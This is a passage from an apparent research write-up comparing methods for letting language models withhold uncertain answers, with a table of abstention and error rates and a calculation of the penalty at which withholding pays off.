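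| Method | Answers withheld | Wrong among all answers | Wrong among withheld answers | Withholding pays if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation check, running example | 20% | 15% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Verify and refute, larger models, SimpleQA (Allen and colleagues) | 42% | 34% | 45% | 1.2 |
| Extra "I don't know" option (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal) | 29% | 40% | 68% | 0.5 |
| "Unknown" chosen by the model (Ling and colleagues) | 34.5% | 21% | 34% | 1.9 |
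| Hidden states, Qwen-2.5-7B on trivia (*DRIFT*) | 20% | 14% | 38% | 1.6 |

The *DRIFT* result is the most useful comparison for the running example because the two have almost the same coverage and base error rate. The *DRIFT* detector lowered the error rate from 14.3% to 8.4%, much more than the example's drop from 15% to 12.5%, but it needs access to the model's internals.

The break-even penalty depends as much on the base error rate as on the method. In both the running example and Second Guess, a withheld answer is about 1.7 times as likely to be wrong as the average answer. At that ratio, withholding is justified at a penalty of 0.5 when 40% of answers are wrong, but requires a penalty of 3 when 15% are. If a model were wrong on 5% of questions, only 8.5% of withheld answers would be wrong at the same ratio, and withholding them would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did almost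 11 times as much harm as a right one did good.
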